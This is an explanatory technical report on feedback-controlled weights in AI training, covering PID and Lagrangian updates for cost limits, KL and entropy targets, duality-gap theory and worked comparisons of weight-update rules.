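# Feedback-controlled weights in multi-objective AI training

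## What a feedback-controlled weight is

Engineers often train an AI system on several objectives at once. For example, a robot should reach its goal without bumping into things, and a language model should score well with its graders while still writing roughly the way it did before. Engineers usually add these objectives together, multiplying one of them by a number, called the weight, that sets how much it counts. Many training runs use a weight fixed in advance, but a feedback-controlled weight changes during training. At each update, the training code measures some quantity, such as how often the robot hits something, compares it with a target value (the set point), and raises or lowers the weight to close the gap.

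The technique uses ideas from control engineering, the field behind thermostats and cruise control. Researchers apply it mostly to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. The rest of this report requires only a few terms from the two fields.

### The basic terms

The *policy*, written π, is the rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, the situation is the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The *reward* is a number that scores what the policy did, and J(π) is the policy's average total reward, with later rewards usually counting a little less.

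A *cost* is a second signal of the same form, except that training should keep it low. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses simulated robots that earn reward for reaching a goal and incur cost for touching hazards on the floor. The hazards often lie on the path to the goal, so reducing cost tends to reduce reward. J_C(π) is the average total cost, which must not exceed the cost limit, d.

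*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\, \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where P is the distribution that has moved, Q is the starting point, and the sum runs over every possible outcome x.

If a policy chooses between two words with probabilities 80% and 20%, and a reference model splits them evenly, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.22, so KL is not a distance in the strict sense, because the order matters. Trainers estimate the divergence from samples because they can't sum over every text a language model might write. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training describes the method, in which the policy writes a response, both models score its tokens, and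 one log-probability is subtracted from the other.

*Entropy* measures how random the policy's choices are. For language models, *EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the average of −log π over the tokens the model generates. The 80/20 policy has an entropy of 0.50 nats, the even split has 0.69, and a policy that always picks the same word has zero. A policy with too little entropy settles on a mediocre answer and stops trying others, while one with too much produces noise.

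### A fixed weight is an exchange rate

With one reward and one cost, the weighted objective is

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) - \lambda\, J_C(\pi)$$

where λ ≥ 0 is the weight. When the penalty is a KL divergence, the custom is to write β instead of λ.

If λ = 2, an extra unit of cost is worth incurring whenever it brings more than two units of reward. λ sets only this exchange rate. The cost limit d is not in the formula, and the cost that the finished policy incurs depends on which trades between cost and reward were available to it. Similarly, a government that taxes emissions sets the price of emitting but not the quantity emitted.

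So the same λ can give quite different results when something else changes, most obviously the scale of the reward. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the best policy stays the same, but the λ that goes with it must also grow tenfold, as Stooke and colleagues point out. They add that the balance between reward and cost can shift considerably during a single run. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) similarly say in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that it is hard to find one value of β that works across problems, or even within one problem, because the problem changes as the policy learns. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained models with the same β but different random seeds, and the models sometimes ended up at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare.

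Searching for the right fixed weight takes a full training run per trial. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a network that had to lose half of its parameters. Starting from one weight that left too many and another that left too few, a bisection search took seven runs to get within a percentage point of the target. In a second test, they trained a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none landed on 70%. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they let the weight adapt instead, and used the same 20 numbers to set how fast it adapted, 15 of them hit the target. They concede that a finer sweep might find a working fixed weight between 1 and 2.15. Even then, someone would have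 to repeat the search for the next task.

Sometimes no fixed weight works. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, the task is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin(x) = ε. If a penalty replaces the limit, the task becomes minimising cos(x) + c·sin(x). For any c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, which violates the limit. For any c above 1, it is at x = 0, where the penalised quantity is zero but cos(x) is at its largest. At c = 1 the two endpoints tie, so no value of c gives the solution in between. A weight that changes during training can reach it, provided that the update rule damps the oscillations it causes.

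A fixed weight can still be appropriate. Ramirez and colleagues, who argue for constraints, grant that a fixed penalty suits a soft preference with no clear threshold. In that case, a feedback loop would have no natural set point to hold.

### The loop, step by step

A run with a feedback-controlled weight repeats a short cycle:

1. Run the current policy and collect a batch of samples (robot episodes, or responses to prompts).
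2. Estimate the measured quantity from the batch, for example the average cost per episode.
3. Subtract the set point. The result is the error. (Control textbooks usually subtract the other way round, which flips the signs.)
4. Pass the error to the controller, the rule that turns the history of errors into the next value of the weight. A positive error raises the weight on a penalty and a negative error lowers it, usually with a floor at zero.
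5. Update the policy on the weighted objective, using the new weight.
6. Start again with the updated policy.

If the cost limit is 25 and the latest batch averages 40, the error is +15, so the weight goes up and the next policy update puts more emphasis on avoiding hazards. If the average later drops to 18, the error is −7, so the weight comes down and the emphasis shifts back towards reward. Stooke and colleagues also divide the combined gradient by 1 + λ, so that a large weight does not produce an excessively large step. Reward and cost then have equal coefficients at λ = 1, and cost makes up three quarters of the total at λ = 3.

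A feedback-controlled weight adds little computation per update, because the run needs the measurement anyway and the controller only does a few sums. Ramirez and colleagues found that runs with an adaptive weight took about 5% longer than runs with a fixed one on the small classifier, and under 2% longer on a sparsity task.

Control engineers have names for the parts of such a loop. In a heated house, the switching rule inside the thermostat is the controller, the house with its heater is the controlled system, the thermometer is the sensor, and an open window is a disturbance. In a training run, the controller is the rule in step 4, the controlled system is the policy together with the algorithm that updates it, and the sensor is the batch estimate. A disturbance is anything other than the weight that moves the measured quantity. The main one is reward learning, because a robot's incentive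 to cut through hazards changes as it gets better at reaching goals. Fresh data can be another. Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting human judgments during some of their runs and retrained the reward model 19 times, so the reward balanced against β kept changing.

Controlling a policy during training is harder than heating a house. A house responds to its heater in much the same way all winter, but a policy changes as it learns, so an increase in the weight that sharply reduces cost in the first hour of training may do little in the tenth. Stooke and colleagues treat the policy update as an unknown nonlinear function because nobody has a formula for it.

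The response is also late. The weight affects cost only by changing the next gradient step, and the policy may need many steps before its behaviour changes much, while the weight keeps moving. Cost estimates are also noisier than thermometer readings. Two batches from the same policy can give noticeably different average costs, and Ramirez and colleagues observe that a weight that follows such estimates tends to fluctuate where it should settle. Like a heater that cannot cool a room, a weight with a floor at zero cannot push cost up when cost is already below the limit.

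### Proportional, integral and derivative action

The controller can react to the current error, the accumulated error, or the rate at which the error is changing. Engineers call these proportional, integral and derivative action, and a controller that uses all three is a PID controller. Caltech's *Cruise control* page describes a simple car cruise control that uses the first two, setting the fuel by the gap between actual and desired speed and by the running total of that gap.

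Suppose the driver sets the speed to 20 metres per second and the road starts to climb. Proportional action opens the throttle in proportion to the present shortfall. It reacts at once, but it cannot hold the set speed on the hill, because the car needs extra throttle all the way up and proportional action supplies it only while the car is slow. The car therefore settles somewhat below 20, and this constant gap is called the steady-state error. A higher gain, which means a stronger reaction to the same shortfall, shrinks the gap. On a standard test system in *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020), gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave gaps of 50%, 33% and 17% of the requested change. The response oscillates more as the gain rises, and at a gain of 8 the loop is unstable.

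Integral action adds up the shortfall over time. While the car is too slow, the total grows and the throttle opens further, and the total stops growing only when the shortfall is gone. Åström and Murray show that, very generally, a loop with integral action settles with zero error if it settles at all. The drawback is that the total includes past errors. At the top of the hill, it still contains all the extra throttle the climb needed, so the car runs too fast until errors in the other direction reduce the total.

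Derivative action reacts to how quickly the speed is changing. The speed drops fast at the foot of the hill, so derivative action opens the throttle before a large shortfall builds up. It is a straight-line forecast and magnifies any noise in the readings, which helps explain why engineers often leave it out. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong in which 94.4% of the controllers used only proportional and integral action and 3.7% used all three. Training measurements are also noisy, so one would expect derivative action to be often left out there too.

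In a training run with a cost limit, proportional action responds to how far the latest batch's cost is over the limit, integral action responds to the sum of that excess over all batches so far, and derivative action responds to the rise in cost from one batch to the next.

### A short history

Optimisation theory has long used Lagrange multipliers, which are weights on constraints. In *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1988), Platt and Barr gave a neural network an extra unit that found the multiplier's value by accumulating the constraint violation over time. They noticed that the network could oscillate around the constraint before settling. In 2017 Schulman and colleagues described a variant of PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm later used to train language models, in which β doubles or halves when the KL divergence between successive policies strays too far from a target.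 In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues were the first to fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human preferences, and they used a controller on β to hold the model at a chosen KL from its pretrained version. In 2020 Stooke and colleagues recognised that the traditional multiplier update is integral control and added proportional and derivative terms, which as far as they knew nobody had done before for a learned multiplier. Yang and colleagues applied proportional-integral control to the entropy of language models in 2025, using a weight that shifts the balance between rewarded and penalised samples. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues for monitoring and controlling entropy throughout training, though with other mechanisms. Lambert reports that practice has moved away from KL controllers and back to a small constant β or, in many recipes for reasoning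 models, to no KL term.

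## Choosing the measured quantity and the set point

### Fixed or controlled

A fixed weight suits soft preferences, such as how polite a summary should be, because these have no set point for a controller to hold. Ramirez and colleagues also acknowledge that a fixed weight leaves the standard training pipeline unchanged and often gives a usable baseline, while training with constraints can oscillate or diverge. They object only to using that convenience to justify treating a firm requirement as a trade-off.

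Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, compared learned and fixed weights on a simulated 320-megawatt nuclear plant. The agent sets the plant's power output. It loses reward when output differs from the grid's demand, and it receives a penalty of 1 for each time step in which either of two heat-exchanger temperatures is outside its limit. One agent learned a weight for each limit during training, and five others trained with fixed weights.

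| Weight | Score (higher is better) | Average size of violation | Share of time in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | −251.84 | 0.000033 | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | −1600.28 | 0.6652 | 36.98% |
| 0.2 | −746.00 | 0.2611 | 9.23% |
| 0.3 | −261.85 | 0.000051 | 0.39% |
| 0.4 | −258.42 | 0.000036 | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | −273.03 | 0.000095 | 0.49% |

The learned weights ended up close to 0.4 and 0.5, and fixed weights in that range did nearly as well, so the main benefit of learning the weight here was that it replaced a search for a good fixed weight. The learned version has the best figure in every column, but its lead over a fixed weight of 0.4 is small, and the table has only one figure per setting, with no error bars. The learned weights also started at zero, so the agent learned to follow demand before it learned to respect the limits, which may explain some of the lead.

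The update rule in this study raises the weights while the agent breaks a limit but never lowers them. Sun and colleagues chose this to stop the agent from oscillating between safe and unsafe behaviour. However, a weight that rises too far stays too high, which can reduce reward for the rest of the run.

### What to measure

Sometimes training cannot use the quantity the engineer cares about. Sun and colleagues wanted a high probability that a whole episode passes without a violation, but this probability has no usable gradient. They instead limited the expected number of violating steps, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one violation, so keeping the expected number below 0.01 keeps that probability below 1%. They also discount later steps and tighten the limit to compensate.

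A limit on the expected number of violating steps can be much stricter than the same limit on the probability of a violation. Suppose one episode in 1,000 goes wrong and stays outside the limits for 50 steps. The probability of a violation is 0.001, but the expected number of violating steps per episode is 0.05, so a controller with a set point of 0.01 would keep raising the weight even though the policy already meets the real requirement.

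Averages can also hide bad episodes. A robot that meets a cost limit of 25 on average may incur 0 in half of its episodes and 50 in the other half. A weight on the average cost is therefore unsuitable when every episode must stay within the limit. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an alternative by Sootla and colleagues, in which the policy receives its remaining allowance as an input and the reward becomes minus infinity once the allowance runs out.

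A feedback loop controls a quantity only in the setting where the run measures it. Ramirez and colleagues note that meeting a constraint on training data does not guarantee meeting it on new data, and that fixed penalties have the same problem. The power-plant agent learned in a fast, approximate simulator. When Sun and colleagues moved it to a detailed physics simulator, its actions began to oscillate as one temperature approached its limit, which destabilized other parts of the plant.

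Setting the limit a little below the real tolerance is one partial remedy, and Stooke and colleagues mention such safety margins. Trainers can base a cost limit on a tolerance, but they usually have to find a target for entropy or a reward model's score by experiment.

### An upper limit or an exact value

A set point can be an upper limit or an exact target, and this determines whether the controller may use a negative weight. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard rule that the weight on an upper limit stays at zero or above, while the weight on an exact target can also be negative.

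Suppose the cost limit is 25 and a robot trained on reward alone averages 18. With an upper limit, the weight falls to zero and stays there unless the average later rises above 25, at which point it becomes positive again. With an exact target, the weight turns negative, which adds a bonus for cost, so the robot learns to hit more things until it averages 25.

A controller that holds a quantity at a set point raises it whenever it falls below that point. This makes no sense for collisions, so harms should have an upper limit instead. Entropy needs control in both directions because a policy can be too random or not random enough. A controller that could only lower entropy would do nothing when the policy became too predictable.

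### The weight as a price

Let P(d) be the highest reward that any policy can earn while keeping its average cost at or below d. Where this function is smooth, the weight at the optimum is its slope:

$$\lambda^* = P'(d)$$

λ*, the value at which the weight settles, is the reward given up for each unit by which the limit tightens. If the weight settles at 0.5 under a limit of 25, lowering the limit to 24 would reduce the reward by about half a unit. If the weight settles near zero, the limit barely reduces the reward, so the engineer could probably tighten it.

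The reward lost per unit of tightening never falls as the limit d tightens, because P is concave (its slope never increases as d grows). Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* by mixing policies. If a coin toss before each episode selects either the best policy for a limit of 20 or the best one for a limit of 30, the constrained quantity averages at most 25 and the average reward is halfway between P(20) and P(30). P(25) is therefore at least that halfway value. They also show that a single randomised policy can match the mixture by visiting the same situations and taking the same actions equally often.

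The weight is useful for choosing a safety margin once the loop has settled. At a weight of 0.5, setting the limit 3 units below the real tolerance lowers reward by at least 1.5 units. During training, the weight can't be read this way because it also reflects past errors. Stooke and colleagues note that even a weight that starts at exactly the right value may drift, because each update only partly optimises the policy.

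### Which set points are reachable

Two runs give the range of possible costs. A run with the weight fixed at zero shows the unconstrained cost, and a run trained on cost alone shows roughly the lowest cost that training can achieve. If the limit is above this range, the weight has no effect. If the limit is below it, no policy can comply, and the weight keeps rising without settling, which control engineers call windup.

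Setting the limit at the bottom of the range also causes a problem. Paternain and colleagues' theory requires Slater's condition, meaning some policy must keep its cost strictly below the limit. If costs cannot be negative, no policy can do this when the limit is zero, so a small positive limit is safer.

Every controller also assumes that raising the weight lowers the measured quantity. Sohrabi and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and argue that it holds because a larger weight shifts the optimiser's effort towards the constraint. For policies that are fully optimal, a short proof is possible. Let policy 1 be the best at weight λ₁ and policy 2 the best at a larger weight λ₂, with rewards J₁ and J₂ and costs C₁ and C₂. Then:

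$$J_1 - \lambda_1 C_1 \ge J_2 - \lambda_1 C_2$$

$$J_2 - \lambda_2 C_2 \ge J_1 - \lambda_2 C_1$$

Adding the two lines cancels the rewards and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0, so C₂ cannot exceed C₁.

The proof assumes fully optimised policies, but real policies are only partly optimised, so a very large weight may simply disrupt learning. The proof also assumes that the controller measures the same quantity that the weight multiplies. If the weight multiplies an approximate safety score while the controller measures actual collisions, collisions could rise as the score improves.

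Before building a controller, an engineer can check all of this with a short sweep of fixed weights. The engineer trains briefly at several weights, including zero, lets the measured quantity settle and plots it against the weight. The power-plant table can serve as such a sweep. The share of time in violation is 37% at a weight of 0.1, 9% at 0.2 and 0.39% at 0.3. A set point of 5% therefore looks reachable between 0.2 and 0.3, though the curve is so steep there that small changes in the weight would have large effects. Beyond 0.3 the curve is nearly flat, with a slight rise at 0.5. Raising the weight further would probably do little, and the table gives no reason to expect that a set point of 0.1% is reachable.

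A large gap between neighbouring points is worth filling in with more runs, which can distinguish a steep slope from a real jump. The range measured in short runs may shift as the policy gets better at earning reward.

### When no weight holds the target

Suppose that training can produce three policies and that the cost limit is 4.

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 10 − 8λ |
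| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 5 − 4λ |

C meets the limit exactly and earns more than B, the only other policy that complies. But C scores higher than B only when λ is below 0.75 and higher than A only when λ is above 1.25, so no weight gives C the highest score. A scores highest whenever λ is below 1, and B whenever it is above 1.

A controller now adjusts the weight λ. While λ is below 1, training produces A, whose cost is 4 over the limit, so the controller raises λ. Once λ passes 1, training switches to B, whose cost is 4 under the limit, so the controller lowers λ. The weight hovers around 1 while the policy alternates between A and B. If each is used half the time, the run averages a reward of 6 and a cost of 4, which is better than C. But training ends with only one of them, and that policy is deployed. A has twice the permitted cost, while B has a reward of 2, compared with 5 for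 C.

With mixtures of A and B available, P(d) = 2 + d for every limit d between 0 and 8. The correct weight is the slope of P, which is 1 whether the limit is 2, 4 or 7, so we can't use the weight to choose a mixture.

### Zero duality gap and the last policy

The main theoretical result on such problems seems at first to rule out this failure. For any weight λ ≥ 0, the expression

$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi \; \big[\, J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d) \,\big]$$

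is an upper bound on the reward available within the limit, because a policy that meets the limit loses nothing from the penalty term. In the example, D is 8 at λ = 0.5, 6 at λ = 1 and 10 at λ = 2. The lowest bound is 6. The duality gap is the difference between this lowest bound and the best reward that is actually achievable. If A, B and C are the only policies, the best achievable reward is C's 5 and the gap is 1. If the policy may also mix A and B at random, the best is 6 and the gap is zero.

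Paternain and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero in constrained reinforcement learning if rewards are bounded, Slater's condition holds and every randomised policy is available. This is surprising because non-convex problems like this one usually have a gap. The proof relies on the concavity of P. Because the gap is zero, adjusting the weight alone is enough to find the best achievable reward.

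Neural networks cannot represent every policy, but the paper shows that the resulting gap is at most proportional to the network's approximation error. In its test, an agent had to cross a river by a long safe bridge rather than a short unsafe one. The gap effectively vanished when the best route was computed at each weight, and it grew when the agent had to treat larger blocks of the map alike. The paper acknowledges that many networks in use output only the mean and perhaps the spread of an action. Such a network cannot represent an even split between two quite different actions, and the result may depend on policies of that kind.

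The theorem concerns the value of the best policy, and the convergence result likewise concerns D(λ). Neither guarantees that training ends with a good policy. In the example, λ can converge to 1 and D to 6 while the current policy is still A. At λ = 1, A, B and every mixture of them score 2, so the weighted objective does not favour the mixture that meets the limit.

Two years later, the same four researchers made this point in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). They show that the best policies for a constrained problem are always among the highest-scoring policies at the optimal weights, but that many that do not solve the constrained problem can be among them too. In their example, an agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible at a base between them. Tossing a coin at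 every move solves the problem. If the weights for both regions are below 1, the highest-scoring policy returns to the base as often as it can. If the larger weight is above 1, the highest-scoring policy stays in that region forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy has the same score. The researchers argue that such cases are common, because a problem with fixed weights always has a best policy that involves no chance, while constrained problems often need one that does.

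### Letting the weight run after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues respond by making the weight an input to the policy, alongside what the agent observes, instead of seeking a single final policy. During training, they draw weights at random and teach the policy to do well at each one. The controller runs only when the agent is in use. The agent acts for a while at the current weight, the system measures how far each requirement is from being met, and the controller adjusts the weight accordingly before the agent continues.

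The weight then records past shortfalls. In the two-region example, the agent spends too little time in one region until the accumulated shortfall pushes that region's weight past 1. The agent then stays in that region until the other has fallen behind. Its long-run average behaviour meets the requirements, although no single stretch does. This provably happens with probability one if Slater's condition holds, the signals are bounded and the measurements are unbiased. The average reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the controller's step size and B bounds how far one step's signal can be from its requirement. In a larger test with four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

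In ordinary training, which updates the policy and the weight together, the policy also switches back and forth, but more slowly because it has to relearn its behaviour each time. In one run, the policy switched about 8,000 rollouts after the weight crossed 1, and this delay made the temporary violations larger.

This approach suits requirements on long-run averages, such as wear on a machine. It requires measuring the cost during use, and the cost will exceed the limit some of the time. In the A, B, C example, the deployed system would keep alternating between costs of 8 and 0, so the approach is unsuitable if even one episode at 8 is unacceptable.

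### Making the last policy converge

Many theoretical guarantees for these methods apply to a mixture policy, which requires storing every policy from the run and drawing one at random for each use. In *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that this takes a lot of memory and that any single draw may badly violate the limit. (A constrained MDP, or Markov decision process, is a formal model of a problem with rewards, costs and limits.) Averaging the networks' parameters does not work either, because the resulting network does not generally behave like the average of the originals. So practitioners deploy the last policy, which the guarantee does not cover.

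*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding and Zhang, 2023) changes the objective so that the last policy itself converges, by adding an entropy bonus and a small penalty on large weights. The entropy bonus gives each weight a single best policy, which changes smoothly with the weight. Suppose a policy picks among A, B and C at random and the bonus is half of its entropy in nats. At λ = 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the best policy then has an average cost of about 6.5, 4.0 and 1.5, instead of jumping from 8 to 0. At λ = 1 it picks A and B 47% of the time each and C 6% of the time, for a reward of 5.94, so making the answer stable lowers the reward by 0.06.

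Ding and Zhang's second method uses *optimistic* gradient steps, which extrapolate from the latest change. Sohrabi and colleagues note that their PI controller includes the optimistic gradient method as a special case, so this theory is closely related to the controllers engineers use.

Lu and colleagues instead add a penalty on the square of the violation, a classic technique called the augmented Lagrangian. With λ = 1 and a penalty coefficient of 1/4, A and B each score 4 in the example and C scores 5, so C finally wins if no mixtures are available. If mixtures are available, the even mixture wins with 6.

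These guarantees require a lot of computation. For an error of at most ε in both reward and constraint, the augmented Lagrangian method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations, so halving the error takes 64 times as many. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to roughly 1/ε³·⁵, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many. Its method takes one policy step per weight update after a careful start, and it doesn't rely on the assumption, used in many earlier results, that a run could begin in any possible situation.

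The proofs cover tables of actions and simple parametric policies, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental. On simulated robot tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, the augmented Lagrangian method performed about as well as two established algorithms, one of them PPO with an ordinary learned multiplier.

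## Choosing the rule that updates the weight

Once an engineer has a measured quantity and a set point, the controller takes only a line or two of arithmetic. In the formulas below, y_k is the measured quantity at update k, s is the set point, and e_k = y_k − s is the error. The rules differ in how much they store from earlier updates and in whether they multiply the weight or add to it.

### Rules that multiply the weight

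The crudest rule doubles the weight when the measurement is well above the set point and halves it when the measurement is well below:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \begin{cases} 2\lambda_k & \text{if } y_k > b\,s \\ \lambda_k/2 & \text{if } y_k < s/b \\ \lambda_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the PPO version, the band factor b is 1.5, and each correction doubles or halves the weight. Schulman and colleagues chose the factors 1.5 and 2 by rule of thumb and report that the algorithm is not very sensitive to them. The starting weight hardly matters either, because the rule corrects it quickly. Ten doublings multiply the weight by about 1,000. The rule stores only the current weight and needs no gain matched to the units of the problem. However, it is coarse, since the weight can only be the starting value times a power of two, and the measured quantity can stay up to 50% above the set point indefinitely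 without triggering a correction.

Such large steps suit PPO because it measures the KL divergence caused by a single policy update, so each measurement reflects the full effect of the latest weight. A robot's collision rate might take ten updates to respond, and by then doubling the weight at every update would have multiplied it by 1,024.

A gentler rule multiplies the weight by a number close to 1:

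$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k\,(1 + K\,\tilde e_k), \qquad \tilde e_k = \mathrm{clip}(e_k/s,\,-0.2,\,0.2)$$

The clip function replaces anything above 0.2 with 0.2 and anything below −0.2 with −0.2. Ziegler and colleagues used this rule with K = 0.1, so the weight changes by at most 2% per update and takes about 35 updates to double at that rate. Clipping limits the effect of outlier batches. With a set point of 4, a reading of 400 raises the weight by the same 2% as a reading of 5. Dividing the error by the set point removes the units, so the same gain works for a set point of 2 or 20, but the set point can't be zero.

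verl, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning, includes this rule but calculates the gain as the number of steps taken divided by a "horizon" that the user chooses. Doubling the number of steps per update therefore doubles the gain, and the weight moves at about the same pace per step.

Ziegler and colleagues call their rule a "log-space proportional controller". The name describes how the weight changes, but the weight itself behaves differently. Taking logarithms gives

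$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \ln(1 + K\tilde e_k) \approx \ln \lambda_k + K\tilde e_k$$

and repeating this from the first update gives

$$\ln \lambda_{n} \approx \ln \lambda_0 + K \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \tilde e_k$$

The logarithm of the weight is a running total of past errors, so this is integral control. When the error reaches zero, the weight stays where earlier errors left it, and only errors in the other direction bring it down. Under proportional control, the log-weight would return to its baseline. The doubling rule is also integral control, with each error reduced to +1, 0 or −1 and a gain of ln 2.

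### Adding the error to the weight

The standard rule in constrained reinforcement learning adds a multiple of the error and stops at zero:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max(0,\; \lambda_k + K_I\, e_k)$$

The rule searches for the lowest value of D(λ), the upper bound on reward from the previous section. Raising λ by one unit changes J − λ(J_C − d) by −(J_C − d), so a step downhill adds a multiple of J_C − d to the weight. (Optimisation papers usually write the problem as a minimisation, which reverses the signs, and so they call the rule gradient ascent on the Lagrange multiplier.)

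The weight is K_I times the sum of all errors so far, apart from any that the floor at zero cut off. The rule has only one gain to choose, it leaves no steady-state error if the loop settles, and much of the convergence theory for constrained reinforcement learning assumes it. But it is sensitive to outliers. If the set point is 4, K_I is 0.5 and the measured cost is 400 for a single batch, the weight jumps by 198. Even if the cost then stayed at zero, the weight would fall by only 2 per update and take 99 updates to undo the jump.

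OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, implements this rule in a few lines. The code defines a loss of −λ(J_C − d), passes it to whichever PyTorch optimiser the user names, and then clamps the weight to at least zero, with an optional upper bound. Plain gradient descent reproduces the formula above. But Adam, a common choice for neural networks, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so its first step is about the same whether the cost is 1 over the limit or 100 over.

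### Adding a reaction to the present error

PI control adds a term for the latest error:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\Big(0,\; K_P\, e_k + K_I \sum_{i=0}^{k} e_i\Big)$$

The code has to store only the running total, which supplies the whole weight once the error is zero.

Sohrabi and colleagues show that PI control can also be written as a correction to the previous weight. Without the smoothing that they add, it is

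$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + K_I\, e_k + K_P\,(e_k - e_{k-1})$$

This version makes it easier to see why the proportional term helps. When the cost is too high but falling, the K_I term still pushes the weight up, while the K_P term pushes it down because the error has shrunk.

The two versions give the same weight only while it stays above zero. Suppose the limit is 25, K_P is 1, K_I is 0.5, the weight is at zero, and the cost rises from 15 to 22. In the first version, with the running total also floored at zero, the proportional term is −3 and the weight stays at zero. In the second, which floors the weight at zero after each update, the present error contributes −1.5 and the change in error contributes 7, so the weight jumps to 5.5 although the cost is still within the limit. This early reaction may be welcome, but an engineer who copies gains from one version to the other will get different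 behaviour.

### The derivative term

The full rule of Stooke and colleagues computes three numbers at each update and combines them:

$$\Delta = J_C - d$$

$$I \leftarrow \max(0,\; I + \Delta)$$

$$\partial = \max(0,\; J_C - J_{C,\text{prev}})$$

$$\lambda = \max(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial)$$

The code then saves J_C as the previous cost for the next update. Both I and the previous cost start at zero. With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule reduces to plain integral control.

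The derivative term can raise the weight before the policy breaks the limit. When the robot's cost rises from 15 to 22 under a limit of 25, with K_P and K_D both at 1, the proportional term is −3 and the derivative term is +7. The weight therefore becomes 4 while the cost is still three units below the limit.

The derivative is set to zero when the cost falls, because Stooke and colleagues wanted the term to resist increases in cost without slowing decreases. Without this rule, a fall in cost would make the term negative and lower the weight. For example, if the limit is 4 and the cost drops from 10 to 8, the term would take 2 off the weight while the cost is still twice the limit.

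They also take the derivative of the cost, while FSRL, another open-source library that implements their method, uses the derivative of the error. The two derivatives are equal as long as the limit is constant. But if an engineer lowers the limit from 35 to 10 during a run, the error immediately rises by 25, and FSRL's derivative term reacts as if the robot's cost had jumped by 25.

### Five rules on the same measurements

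Suppose the set point is 4 and the measurements from five successive batches are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 3. The errors are then 6, 4, 2, 0 and −1. The table shows the weight after each measurement.

| Rule | Start | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling or halving (band factor 1.5) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Multiplicative (K = 0.1, clip at 0.2) | 1 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
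| Integral (K_I = 0.5) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.5 |
| PI (K_P = 1, K_I = 0.5) | 0 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4.5 |
| PID (K_D = 1, other gains as for PI) | 0 | 19 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4.5 |

The levels depend on the gains and starting values, so the useful comparison is between the shapes of the rows. The measurements are fixed in advance, but in training they would change in response to the weight. The table therefore shows how each rule reacts to a given history but can't show which rule would best reduce the cost.

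Integral control keeps raising the weight until the error is gone. At the third measurement, the cost has fallen from 10 to 6 and is still falling, yet the weight rises again. When the cost drops below the set point, the weight is 5.5, close to its peak. The weights in the multiplicative row follow the same pattern on a much smaller scale, as expected if the multiplicative rule is integral control on the logarithm of the weight.

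PI control reacts most strongly at the start and begins lowering the weight while the cost is still too high. The weight drops from 9 to 8 when the cost is 6, and by the last measurement it is half its peak. At the fourth measurement, PI and integral control both give a weight of 6, because the error is zero and only the running total of errors contributes to the weight.

The doubling rule stops at 4 because a reading of 6 is exactly at the top of its band, which runs from about 2.7 to 6.

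The PID row differs from the PI row only at the first update. Because the previous cost starts at zero, the code treats the first reading of 10 as a rise of 10. The error in FSRL also starts at zero, so with the same gains its first weight would be 15. FSRL's default gains are much smaller (0.05, 0.0005 and 0.1) and give a first weight of 0.90, of which 0.60 comes from the derivative. Setting the previous cost equal to the first measurement avoids the jump. The rule doesn't add up derivative terms, so the jump affects the weight for only one update, although its effect on the policy may last longer.

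### Keeping the policy step the same size

A weight of 19 need not enlarge the policy step, because Stooke and colleagues divide the combined gradient by 1 + λ. With u = λ/(1 + λ), the result is

$$(1-u)\,\nabla J - u\,\nabla J_C$$

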